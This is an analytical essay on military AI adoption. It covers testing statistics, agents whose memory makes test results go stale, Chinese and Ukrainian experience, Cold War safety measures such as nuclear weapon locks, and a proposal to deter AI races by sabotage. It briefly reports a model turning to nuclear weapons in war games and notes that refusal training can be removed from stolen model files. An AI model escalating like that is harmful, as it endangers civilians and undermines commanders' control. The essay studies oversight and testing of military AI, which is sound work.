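Suppose an army wants a program that finds vehicles in drone video, and a company has one that works in its laboratory. The army first needs a contract, and officials may spend months comparing bids and negotiating terms without learning whether the program can tell a tank from a tractor. But a good contract can prevent trouble later. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) recommends clauses on performance and data rights, so that the armed force isn't stuck with a model it can't inspect or update. Negotiators may also discover that a product doesn't suit the job. According to The Cipher Brief, the Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so a unit that expects the enemy to cut its communications needs a different product.

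The company then needs footage from the army's own drones. Some of it is secret, some belongs to offices that have no reason to share it, and someone has to label the vehicles by hand. This work can reveal that the army has filmed almost nothing in snow, so a program trained on the footage wouldn't be ready for winter even if it did well in summer.

Security staff have to authorise the program before it can run on a military network. They examine its components and connections, and may have to start again for every new network. They can find a hidden way for an intruder to get in, but they don't check whether the program recognises tanks.

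Test engineers try the program in fog, at dusk and against camouflage, and they often have to wait for aircraft, a firing range or the right weather. When they find a fault, they send the program back to the company and have to repeat some of the trials.

If the program will guide a weapon, lawyers must also decide whether the army can lawfully use it. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires such a review. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. If the lawyers conclude that a weapon can't distinguish soldiers from civilians in a city, they might restrict it to the open sea. But they depend on the engineers' test results, so inadequate tests can lead them to approve a weapon they would have rejected after better ones.

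Crews then have to take time from other duties to learn the program. Exercises can expose faults in how people use it. Browne and Bailey warn that operators may trust a machine so much that they miss its mistakes, or so little that they ignore its good advice.

The last delay comes from the commander, who may not want to rely on the program. He may know something the engineers didn't, for instance that tomorrow's mission crosses farmland full of tractors. But if he leaves the program switched off without reporting why, nobody else learns from his doubts and the company can't correct the fault.

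### Which delays find faults?

A delay makes a system safer when somebody uses the time to learn how it fails, and somebody with the power to act hears about it. Browne and Bailey imagine a vision program that works in daylight but not at dusk. After trials reveal the weakness, the developers retrain the program on more images taken at dusk and the engineers test it again, which delays delivery to the army but improves the program.

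Other delays take up time without making the AI safer. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, cites researchers at a Chinese naval academy who complain that the military keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitises it. Waiting for this data doesn't help developers find faults in a model, and mistakes made in copying it by hand may create new ones.

Needless delays can also leave less time for testing, which comes late in the process. If a programme has 12 months and contracting takes seven of them instead of four, the engineers may get two months for trials instead of five. Officials who speed up contracting could therefore make a system safer without delaying it. Under Hegseth's January strategy, a board can waive both contracting and testing requirements, so the effect on safety depends on which ones it waives.

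### Passing a demonstration

The Pentagon has long used technology readiness levels to decide whether a new technology is mature. The scale runs from 1, when scientists have observed the basic principles, to 9, when the finished system has worked in operation. Browne, of the US Air Force, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, argue that the scale suits hardware better than AI. An AI system can reach level 7, a prototype demonstration in an operational setting, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The scale also doesn't measure data quality or whether users understand the system.

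Browne and Bailey want every military AI system to pass five separate gates. Its behaviour must match the commander's intentions and the rules of engagement, and trials must justify confidence in it. Someone must be responsible for monitoring it and able to shut it down. Its training data must suit the mission, and the people who will use it must be ready. Because the gates are separate, a system that performs very well in a demonstration would still fail if its operators were untrained.

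Browne and Bailey describe the oversight measures as "deliberate frictions". Their framework would allow faster checks in wartime, and would sometimes let a force deploy a system that had only partly passed one gate, provided that commanders knew about the shortfall. This seems better than an all-or-nothing rule, which a desperate government would ignore. But the framework is a proposal, and they don't report trying it on a real programme. They don't set most of the pass marks, and they admit that formal oversight can turn into box-ticking. A vague gate could delay a system without finding any faults.

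### Three thousand trials

Showing that a system rarely fails takes a surprising number of trials. Suppose the army will accept the program only if it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. A program that fails exactly that often has a 99.9% chance of getting through one trial, but only about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of getting through 3,000 without a failure. So if the program completes 3,000 trials without failing, the army can be 95% confident that it meets the standard. At 50 trials a day, this takes 60 days.

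The test is also hard for good programs to pass. A program with a true failure rate of one in 2,000 uses, half what the army allows, has a 78% chance of failing at least once during the test. If the engineers allow for one failure from the start, they need about 4,750 trials, or 95 days.

If the supplier replaces the model every month, the engineers can complete only 1,500 trials before the next one arrives. Even with no failures, they can be 95% confident only that the program fails less than about once in 500 uses, and by then the supplier is withdrawing the model they tested. To finish testing within three days and use the program for the rest of the month, they would need to run 1,000 trials a day.

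A short test is still useful. Three days at the original rate gives 150 trials, enough to rule out a program that fails once in 50 uses. Testers spend most of the remaining 57 days looking for rarer faults, so a hurried army is most likely to miss those.

The army could also replace the model less often. If it adopted a new one every six months, it could keep using the old one during the 60 days of trials, and would miss out on the new model's improvements only for that time. Simulation is another option, since a computer can run thousands of trials overnight, but a simulator contains only the kinds of fog and camouflage that its makers thought of.

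Engineers don't always have to repeat every test when a system is updated. If the update changes only the colour of a map, the old trials still count. But if the supplier has retrained the model, someone has to explain why the old results should apply to the new version, and it is hard to do this convincingly for large neural networks.

### Agents that change between tests

The calculation assumes that every trial tests the same program and that one trial doesn't affect the next. Both assumptions may be false for AI agents, even if nobody installs a new model. The Department of War promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" when it announced Agent Network in June 2026. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) ask whether existing methods could support such a promise. Command and control is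 the work of directing forces, from setting a commander's aims to adjusting orders as the situation changes.

They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind them. They argue that AI agents weaken all eight. One assumption is that engineers can sort a system's possible actions into groups and test a sample from each. In one of their invented examples, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit to another area, and also moving the unit that protects the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester could file both under "reassign a unit" and test only the harmless one.

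Another assumption is that a test result stays valid until somebody changes the system, which may not hold for an agent that keeps a memory. An agent that helps a ship's crew track nearby vessels might carry its memory, including its own guesses, from one watch to the next. The officer coming on duty may be unable to tell those guesses from real sightings. After a month, the agent could behave differently than it did in testing, even though its version number is the same.

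Engineers may also learn less from repeated trials than the number of trials suggests. If an agent's early choices shape its later ones, its errors can come in clusters. If the 3,000 trials succeed or fail together in groups of ten, they provide only as much evidence as 300 independent trials, which is enough to show a failure rate below one in 100 but not below one in 1,000.

Richard and colleagues think engineers can still test agents to support narrower claims, for example that an agent is reliable in one stated role, or that software will block certain actions before the agent can carry them out. They also suggest keeping a frozen copy of the agent that passed the tests and regularly giving it some of the working agent's inputs. If the two start to give different answers, the old test results may no longer apply. Under this approach, part of the testing continues after deployment, and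 approval expires unless someone renews it.

Their conclusions come from reading and about a dozen interviews, not from trials of any military agent. Secret programmes may already have solved some of these problems, and many of the remedies are new and untested in command and control. They don't address whether human supervisors can keep up, which they call the largest gap. But they warn that an officer who approves nearly everything has in effect handed the decision to the machine, and they want armed forces to record how often officers reject its recommendations and why. Those records would give engineers usable evidence about why commanders distrust the machine.

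### China has different obstacles

Chinese specialists have described some of the same problems. Bresnick studied 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, many of them by military officers or defence engineers. These specialists distrusted AI whose reasoning nobody could explain, and worried that weak testing and standards would hold back the Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They also lacked combat data, because China hasn't fought a war for more than four decades and its exercises are smaller and less intense than real fighting.

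These articles are several years old, and their authors may have censored themselves or known little about secret projects. Later research suggests that the concerns persist. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 100 articles, found that many Chinese decision-makers are starting to recognise major challenges in fitting AI into their forces. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the American research institute NBR, lists political risk and a lack of trustworthy data among the obstacles to using AI in command.

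The Communist Party's demand for control adds a political delay. Political commissars, who enforce party loyalty, have the same authority as the commanders they work beside. The analyst Larry Wortzel told The Washington Times (2025) that this may hinder rapid decisions with AI. Sharing authority might occasionally stop a rash order, but a commissar looking for disloyalty is unlikely to notice a software error, such as a program confusing fishing boats with warships.

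Fear of the party's leaders may also corrupt the information that testing needs. By August 2026, Xi Jinping's purges had left only two of the seven members of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces. Lim (2026) argues in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that frightened officers will report what their superiors want to hear, and that planning software will then learn from false reports. The commission warned against "fabricated training results" in rules it issued at the end of 2025. A program that recognises ships from sonar or radar is much less exposed to this problem, because it doesn't rely on officers' reports.

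Lim's evidence comes mainly from keyword searches of the PLA's official newspaper. The newspaper discusses AI and data integrity together in well over 100 articles, but never links bad data to officers' fear of the purges. Lim doesn't identify an AI system that failed for this reason, so the harm is plausible but unproven. If the harm is real, the purges make Chinese planning software less safe without necessarily delaying it.

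Distrust can speed up adoption if leaders distrust their officers more than they distrust machines. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) say in *China's Military AI Wish List* that the PLA sees AI advice as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. But according to Lim, the number of articles in the PLA's newspaper insisting that a human commander has the final say rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Those articles reflect the PLA's public position, but a nervous officer could keep the final say and still approve whatever the program recommends.

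The same research on procurement gives reason not to assume that Chinese adoption is slow. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often of three to six months, which is similar to the deadline for Hegseth's projects. Many seemed aimed at commercial companies that had not worked for the military before. But the requests seem to be mostly for experiments, and a request doesn't show that a working system reached a unit.

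American forces have more recent experience of combat to learn from, and their testers can criticise a weapon without implicitly criticising the country's leader, so each month of delay should make their weapons safer by a larger amount. That advantage depends on keeping the testers, and in a May 2025 memorandum Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent operational testing office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size.

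### What Ukraine's soldiers can and can't find out

Ukraine's experience challenges the view that safety requires slow procedures. An army under attack can't wait a year for a contract, and it soon learns which equipment works. Ukraine recaptured Kherson in November 2022, less than nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes how Ukrainian forces located Russian troops in that campaign using software from the American company Palantir, which combined commercial satellite images with secret intelligence. Carlos Perez, of the security firm TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that Ukraine has shown how to use AI in drone operations and adapt it during the fighting, while the United States is still learning.

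Combat also reveals faults in equipment that passed easier tests. The Californian company Skydio sent drones to Ukraine that struggled against Russian jamming. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, admitted to The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that they had not been very successful at the front. The company used Ukrainian advice in designing its next model. Skydio's engineers probably learned more from a few weeks of war than they would have from several months on a quiet test range.

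This kind of feedback works best for faults that are common and obvious. If a brigade flies 50 drones a day, a fault that affects one flight in 20 will appear two or three times a day, while one that affects one flight in 10,000 will appear about once every 200 days. An entire army flies far more often and could find the rare fault sooner, but only if its units pool their records and someone recognises the pattern.

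Failures are hard to recognise, because a drone that crashes behind enemy lines can't be examined and its crew may blame jamming for a software error. If a drone destroys a car that its program mistook for a military vehicle, the crew may record a success. Soldiers have every reason to complain when a drone misses, but they may never find out when one hits the wrong people.

Some catastrophic faults wouldn't show up in Ukraine. No number of successful drone flights would reveal that a planning program turns to nuclear weapons near a deadline, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's games.

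Feedback from the front can therefore replace some peacetime trials of cheap drones, though people die who would have lived if the drones had been tested on a range first. It is a poor substitute for trials of missile defences or early-warning systems, because their first failure might also be their worst. A government at war could reasonably send a new drone to the front after three days of tests and still insist on months of trials for software that might start a wider war.

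### Why the laboratories don't wait

Slow adoption by armed forces does little to slow the companies that build general models, because those companies have other customers. The Belfer Center paper notes that private firms dominate the production of AI, from designing chips to training the most advanced models, and that governments increasingly depend on them. This is also true to some extent in China. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a Chinese unit that requested a translation and analysis system built on a DeepSeek model in August 2025. Even if the unit spent three years testing the system, DeepSeek would have little reason to delay its next model.

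Suppose a laboratory releases a new model every four months and an army takes two years to approve one. By the time soldiers can use it, the laboratory has released six more. The army may be safer for having waited, but AI development has not slowed, and civilians and other armed forces are already using the newer models. The growing gap also gives ministers a reason to demand fewer tests. Unless the army cuts the delays that don't help it find faults, it may therefore lose useful tests as well.

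For companies that make only weapons, slow procurement can delay development as well as deployment. A drone manufacturer with one government as its customer can run out of money while it waits for an order, which can delay the development of its next drone.

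## When has military rivalry produced safety measures and common standards?

Some of the reviews that delay new weapons today date from the Cold War arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. People who expect AI rivals to adopt safety measures often cite that period, but a safety measure that appeared during a rivalry may owe little to it. Engineers might have proposed the measure anyway, or the rivalry might have created the danger that the measure reduced.

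### Locks on nuclear weapons

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with its European allies for use within minutes of a Soviet attack. That December, members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases. By one account, they found armed aircraft on the runway with foreign pilots in the cockpits and a lone 18-year-old American standing guard. The sentry said he would shoot any pilot who tried to take off without permission. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist advising the committee, told him to shoot the bomb instead. According to a document summary reprinted by OpEdNews, the committee also worried that the United States had legally "lost possession" of these weapons.

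Agnew had already seen a possible remedy. Engineers at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had briefed him that year on new safety components, according to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001; S2C stands for safety, security and control). Many warheads had sensors that prevented arming until they detected, for example, the acceleration of a launch. A demolition charge never goes through anything so distinctive, so Donald Wilkes of Sandia had invented a switch that closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses. Agnew realised that the same switch could keep anyone from using a bomb until an American supplied the code. Stevens took no part in these events and relied on documents and colleagues' memories.

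Engineers developed the switch into the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. On 6 June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for all the weapons the United States had sent to NATO commands, including those held by American forces. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out the options in a memorandum attached to the order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Wiesner thought the available hardware would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter troops from firing without orders in a crisis. It couldn't guarantee that a captured bomb would be useless, which would require a weapon that destroyed itself if someone tampered with the lock. Fitting the locks would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

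The armed services opposed the idea. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. They cared more about readiness, because a commander under attack might wait for a code that never came. Some official studies in 1961 concluded that guards were enough. The services also insisted on changing the original name, "prescribed action link". Some resistance was political. According to *When your security is too secure*, a post on a cryptography mailing list, senior generals thought Kennedy was too young and too liberal, and took the order as a sign that he distrusted them.

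Wiesner's memorandum addressed the concern about readiness. The lock was simple enough not to make the bomb less reliable, and a headquarters that could send an order to fire could also send a code. In an emergency, it could restore the old state of readiness by giving the code to the American custodian in advance. The locks were therefore only a small burden on commanders, although the batteries and chargers for the early equipment proved unreliable and caused resentment.

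When a safety device did reduce readiness, the Air Force bypassed it. Stevens describes a later bomb, the B61-5, which had a safety switch that closed only on a distinctive signal. The ageing F-4 fighters on alert in Europe couldn't send that signal in flight. Stevens wanted the ground crew to send it as late as possible, when they entered the unlocking code, but the Air Force bypassed the switch as soon as crews loaded the bomb. The aircraft then stood on alert with one of the bomb's two safeguards against accidental detonation disabled.

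The locks also spread slowly. In 1963 the Department of Defense put off a decision on locks for Minuteman, the main long-range missile, until officials had considered a feasibility report (*Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963). In 1974, when two NATO members (apparently Greece and Turkey) quarrelled, the US defense secretary learned that many battlefield weapons still had no such lock. In 1981 about half of American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks.

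Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force set the code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros for years. The Pentagon denied this to Congress, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). A 1973 manual does include an instruction for crews to leave eight code wheels at zero under normal conditions, but that doesn't show whether zeros would have worked as a code. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, writes that Blair confused permissive action links, which block the arming of a warhead, with a different control that blocks the launch of a missile. If Blair was right, commanders installed a lock as ordered and then made it useless, but the story is too disputed to be strong evidence.

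The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to know about the locks. A Soviet officer who fired without orders could destroy an American city, so the United States would be safer if Soviet weapons had locks too. In December 1962 the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the idea, but not the design, in a public speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. The Soviet Union developed blocking devices, but its leaders had always kept tight control of their warheads and may have wanted locks anyway.

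Without the Soviet threat, the United States would probably not have put nuclear bombs on allied runways, and so would not have needed to lock them there. The locks also made it easier to accept keeping bombs at those bases. Commanders came to accept the locks partly because they could disperse locked weapons more widely in a crisis without losing control of them. This was a form of risk compensation, in which a safety measure leads people to take more risks, though it probably cancelled only part of the locks' benefit.

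### A safety standard for missiles

Air forces used to learn about safety by flying an aircraft until something failed, fixing the fault and flying again. This worked badly for ballistic missiles, because a single failure could destroy the missile, its silo and much of the evidence. To catch up with the Soviet Union, the United States developed missiles, silos and launch equipment at the same time, so engineers sometimes discovered only after construction that the parts didn't work safely together. In December 1960 an elevator failed while lowering a fuelled Titan missile into a test silo in California, and the explosion wrecked the silo. Between June 1963 and May 1964, four Atlas missiles blew up in their silos in New Mexico and Oklahoma.

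The Air Force's missile division opened a system-safety office in July 1960 and issued a safety specification for its contractors, probably in 1962. The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) gives both 1960 and 1962 for the specification. Contractors had to look for hazards while designing a missile and rank them by severity. They were to remove a hazard by redesign if possible, add a safety device or a warning if not, and rely on special procedures only as a last resort. The Air Force extended these rules to aircraft and spacecraft in 1963, and in July 1969 they became MIL-STD-882, a standard for all the services. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) replaced the first edition and called for estimates of how likely each hazard was as well as how severe.

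The missile race helped turn these ideas into contract terms, but it didn't produce them. Two aviation engineers, Amos Wood and William Stieglitz, had argued in 1946 that manufacturers should design safety into an aircraft just as they design in strength. The Atlas explosions came after the 1962 specification, so they can't have prompted it, though they gave contractors a good reason to take it seriously. Without the missile race, ordinary air crashes would probably still have led to something like MIL-STD-882, but later.

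The standard seems to have been cheap for what it achieved. The contractor's safety programme for the Navy's F-14 fighter cost about $5 million over ten years, less than a third of the price of one aircraft. Through 1981, the F-14 had 5.77 accidents from material failure per 100,000 flying hours, compared with 9.52 for the F-4, which had no such programme. The F-14 was newer and also had better technology and different contractors, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the programme.

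MIL-STD-882 still allows an armed force to field something dangerous. A 1966 revision of the specification that preceded it called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", which leaves ample scope for haste. Under the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D*, the 2000 version, contractors must report any remaining risk to an official with the authority to accept it. A hurried official can still accept a large risk, but can't easily deny later having known about it.

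### Why allies share standards

Standardisation, the adoption of common technical or procedural rules, is easiest to explain among allies. A Dutch battery that runs out of shells can borrow German ones only if they fit its guns. Aircraft need to refuel at allied airfields, and pilots need a signal that identifies them to friendly missile crews. NATO now has 32 members, or 496 possible pairs. Arranging a separate radio format for each pair would be an enormous task, whereas a common format requires each member to adapt once. NATO has written well over a thousand standardisation agreements. Rivalry is partly responsible for these agreements, since NATO exists because its members feared a common adversary.

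An agreed standard isn't always the best one available. In the early 1950s Britain developed a light rifle cartridge, but the US Army insisted on a more powerful one, and NATO adopted the American choice. The United States itself switched to a lighter cartridge during the Vietnam War, and NATO accepted that as a second standard in 1980. These agreements let allies share ammunition but didn't ensure that their rifles were reliable.

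Allies also adopt safety standards when one member's accident would hurt another. In July 1967 a rocket went off by mistake on the deck of the American aircraft carrier *Forrestal* and started a fire that set off the ship's bombs and killed 134 people. That disaster and similar ones led the United States and then NATO to set standards for munitions that react less violently when exposed to fire or hit by a bullet. A country that lets allied ships into its ports has a direct interest in what those ships carry. These accidents and the risk allies share explain the standards better than fear of the Soviet Union does.

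The internet is the best-known case of a common standard with a military sponsor. In the 1970s the US Defense Department wanted to connect computers over radio, satellite and telephone networks that couldn't exchange data, so it paid for the development of TCP/IP, a set of rules that lets them do so. The department adopted TCP/IP as its standard in March 1982, and its research network switched over on 1 January 1983. Civilian researchers in France and Britain were working on similar networks, so computers would probably have been connected without the Cold War, though perhaps under different rules.

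Compatibility didn't make those computers secure. In November 1988 a graduate student in the United States released a program that copied itself across the internet and disabled thousands of machines. It spread quickly because many of them ran the same software on the same network. The accident prompted the Pentagon's research agency to fund a centre to coordinate responses to such attacks.

NATO has so far produced more principles than tests for military AI. In October 2021 the allies agreed on six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. Governability includes being able to switch a system off when it does something unintended. A new review board began work on a certification standard in 2023 and hoped to finish it that year, but the alliance's revised strategy of July 2024 still described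 alliance-wide testing as something to build. NATO has moved faster on compatibility. In March 2025 it bought a version of the Maven targeting system from Palantir for its operational headquarters, six months after setting out its requirements. Staff from every member state can now work from the same picture, but they may also all see the same errors, such as a bus identified as a rocket launcher.

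### The hotline and the rules for warships

Adversaries may need to understand each other quickly. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took about 12 hours to receive and decode a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suggesting a settlement. By the time Kennedy's advisers were discussing a reply, a second message with harsher terms had arrived by public radio. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype line. It opened that August and cost far less than a single bomber.

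Several people had proposed such a line before the crisis, but the two governments built it only after the crisis had badly frightened them both. The hotline is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that lowers the risk of misreading an adversary. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship by mistake, and President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the ship. This removed one reason for alarm without requiring him to ground the aircraft. However, the hotline did not make weapons or warning systems more reliable, and it helps only if the other government responds.

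The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet ships followed each other closely, and some captains enjoyed intimidating the other side. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships two days in a row. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea shortly after passing low over an American carrier. Under the agreement, captains must not simulate attacks on the other side's ships or shine searchlights at their bridges, and they must use agreed signals to show what they are about to do. The two navies also meet regularly to discuss complaints.

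The agreement required little of either navy. The Soviets had proposed a fixed minimum distance between ships, but the Americans refused because they wanted to keep watching Soviet vessels at close range. Serious incidents became less common after 1972, and the navies kept meeting through most of the hostile early 1980s. But in February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that were asserting a disputed right of passage in the Black Sea. The rules depended on both governments wanting to avoid a collision.

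### When rivalry defeated safety

In 1972 the Soviet Union also signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or stockpiling germ weapons. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969. Soviet officials later said they hadn't believed this, and in the early 1970s their government secretly expanded its programme, partly under cover of a civilian drug and vaccine agency.

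In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. According to a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, workers had removed a clogged filter, and the next shift did not replace it before starting the machinery. The Soviet government moved weapons production to a larger plant in Kazakhstan. It blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, and the security police took away hospital records. President Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992.

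Rivalry weakened safety. It gave the government a motive for the programme, and because the programme broke a treaty, nobody could inform the city's doctors or discuss the cause openly. American officials suspected an accident within a year but couldn't prove it, so foreign pressure achieved little. Rivalry therefore helps explain why so many people lived downwind of a secret anthrax factory and why its managers faced so little outside criticism. It doesn't explain why someone forgot a filter, and accidents also happen in civilian laboratories.

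Nuclear warning systems failed in the United States, a less secretive country. In November 1979 screens at its air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had put a training exercise into the live computer. The following June a faulty chip caused two more false alarms within days. Engineers corrected both problems by moving software tests to a separate site and adding checks for garbled messages. But the United States kept its option to launch missiles before a reported attack arrived, the policy that made false alarms so dangerous.

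The National Security Archive (2019) traces the demand for speed to American war plans. As soon as the Soviet Union and then China began to develop nuclear weapons, planners classified those countries' most important bases as "time urgent" targets to strike as fast as possible after a warning. Blair (2014) quotes General Lee Butler, who commanded America's strategic forces near the end of the Cold War, as saying that this system "powerfully biased" the president's decision towards launching. More time to check a warning would have made the system safer, but planners feared that the missiles would be destroyed during the check. Stanislav Petrov was under similar pressure when he doubted a satellite warning in 1983.

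### What the successes had in common

Visible accidents often led governments to order fixes that were already known. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. Neither exploded, but one went through nearly all the steps towards detonation. Stevens writes that Sandia had already designed a modification that would have improved the bomb's response to such a crash, and that kits for the Air Force were on their way. After the accident, the Air Force withdrew that type of bomb from service until crews had made the change. Sverdlovsk killed many more people than Goldsboro but didn't lead to any comparable reform, because the government could hide what had happened. The locks on NATO's weapons came from an inspection, without any accident. Whether somebody outside the programme learns of the danger and has the power to act on it seems to matter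 more than whether an accident happens.

Most of the successful measures also did little to reduce military performance. Kennedy's locks worked alongside an order to fire that crews had to wait for anyway, and the naval rules left each side free to follow the other's ships. Waiting longer to check a nuclear warning would have been a serious military disadvantage, and neither side accepted it. Being easy to adopt isn't enough, however. Replacing a filter is one of the cheapest steps in a weapons programme, but the managers at Sverdlovsk didn't do it, and no outsider could close the plant until they did.

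Adversaries cooperate more readily when each gains from the other's safety and neither gains much more than the other. *Great Power Cooperation and Nuclear Risk Management*, a study of three Cold War cases by the American research organisation CNA, found that such cooperation is more likely to last when relative material gains don't seem to matter, leaders think about the long term, and cheating is hard to hide. One case was President Eisenhower's 1955 "Open Skies" proposal to let each side photograph the other's territory from the air. It didn't meet the first condition, because the Soviet Union kept far more secrets and so had more to lose. The ban on biological weapons had no inspections, so the Soviet Union could cheat without much fear of discovery.

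Rivals may not share safety technology even when both would clearly benefit. In the 1990s China asked the United States for help with locks for its nuclear weapons. An accidental Chinese launch would have been bad for Americans too, but the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American warheads.

Sometimes one side doesn't want the other to be safer. The United States and China agreed in 1998 to hold talks on safety at sea, but in April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. American officials say their Chinese counterparts compare safety rules to seat belts for a speeding driver. If China wants American aircraft to stay away from its coast, it has little reason to make their flights safer. A government that wants an adversary to give up a military AI programme might likewise prefer the programme to stay unreliable,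 unless failures could hurt the government's own people.

### Only the survivors can be studied

Most of these cases come from the Cold War, which ended without a nuclear war, but that is weak evidence that safeguards such as the hotline were adequate. If the annual risk of an accidental nuclear war had been 2%, the world would still have had about a 45% chance of getting through 40 years without one. If the annual risk had been 0.1%, the chance would have been about 96%, only about twice as high. The record may also be biased towards success, because if the safeguards had failed, there might be nobody left to write about them.

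The records are also selective. Stevens spent his career promoting the safety features he describes, and he left the outcomes of some disputes for a classified version of his history. Soviet programmes are even harder to study. Historians can easily find measures that were adopted and announced, but proposals that officials rejected may survive only in closed archives or not at all. As a result, safety measures probably appear to have succeeded more often under rivalry than they did.

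### Locks on software

An army would have trouble protecting something like a permissive action link for AI. Designers of nuclear weapons eventually buried the lock deep inside the bomb, so that anyone who tried to bypass it would ruin the weapon. But a thief who copies an AI model's file can run it on another computer without the lock. Training the model to refuse certain orders gives limited protection, because someone who has the file can often train the refusal away. A lock in the hardware of a drone or missile is more promising, since whoever steals the software would still lack the weapon.

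Sandia's engineers insisted on keeping safety features physically separate from the features that controlled who could use a weapon. A similar separation could help with software that changes every month. If a simple circuit blocks a missile's launch until an officer enters a code, engineers can replace the targeting model without fully retesting the circuit. The circuit would prevent an unauthorised launch, but an officer could still authorise an attack on a target that the model had misidentified.

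MIL-STD-882 would need more adaptation because it covers a weapon from design to disposal and works best when the weapon changes slowly. Its rule that someone must accept the remaining risk still makes sense, but it would have to apply again after each important update.

Kennedy could also order locks because the government owned every American bomb and paid for the laboratories that designed them. Commercial companies make the leading AI models, and armed forces are only some of their customers. In 1962 an elected president restricted what his commanders could do with a weapon. When Anthropic tried to keep its restrictions on military use in 2026, the Pentagon replied that a supplier did not belong in the chain of command. A president could adopt the same restrictions without facing that objection.

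AI accidents may also be easier to hide than a bomber crash like the one at Goldsboro, which left wreckage in a farmer's field. If a planning program gives bad advice in a classified exercise, the only evidence may be a log file that belongs to the people with the most reason to keep the failure quiet.

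## Could the threat of sabotage keep both sides from racing?

During the Cold War, locks and safety standards restrained each superpower's own forces, but fear of retaliation did more to stop the superpowers from attacking each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) say they think a similar fear could hold back AI. They propose mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, in which rivals sabotage a state's bid for AI dominance before it succeeds. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

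### Sabotage instead of retaliation

Suppose the United States is a year away from superintelligence and China is two years away. Chinese leaders might fear that the finished system would give the United States a decisive advantage, or that the Americans would lose control of it, with harm to everyone. Either fear would give China a reason to sabotage the project before it is finished. If American leaders expect this, they gain little by hurrying and may stop short of the most threatening step. The same threat restrains China, and neither side has to trust the other or sign an agreement.

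Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a ladder of responses that begins with spying and covert sabotage, goes on to open cyberattacks, and ends, as a last resort, with physical attacks on data centres. They want both sides to know the ladder in advance, so that neither mistakes a limited attack on a computer for the start of a war. They also want data centres built far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also suggests that such a standoff may be the default.

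The threat of sabotage only loosely resembles nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but a saboteur has to act before its rival has done any harm, based on a guess about what an unfinished system will become. Governments also hope never to carry out a nuclear threat, whereas some might welcome an excuse to wreck a competitor's best laboratory.

### How likely must sabotage be?

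A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the threat has to be. Let success be worth V to a state, let being stopped cost it C, and let q be the chance that its rivals stop it. If holding back is worth 0, racing is worth (1 − q)V − qC, so the threat deters the state only when

q > V / (V + C).

If V and C are both 100, the rivals need more than a 50% chance of stopping the project. The state might lose only some chips and six months' work to covert sabotage. If that makes C 25, the rivals need more than an 80% chance. If an attack would bring a wider war and C is 300, anything above 25% is enough. The mild methods that are least likely to start a war therefore have to be the most reliable.

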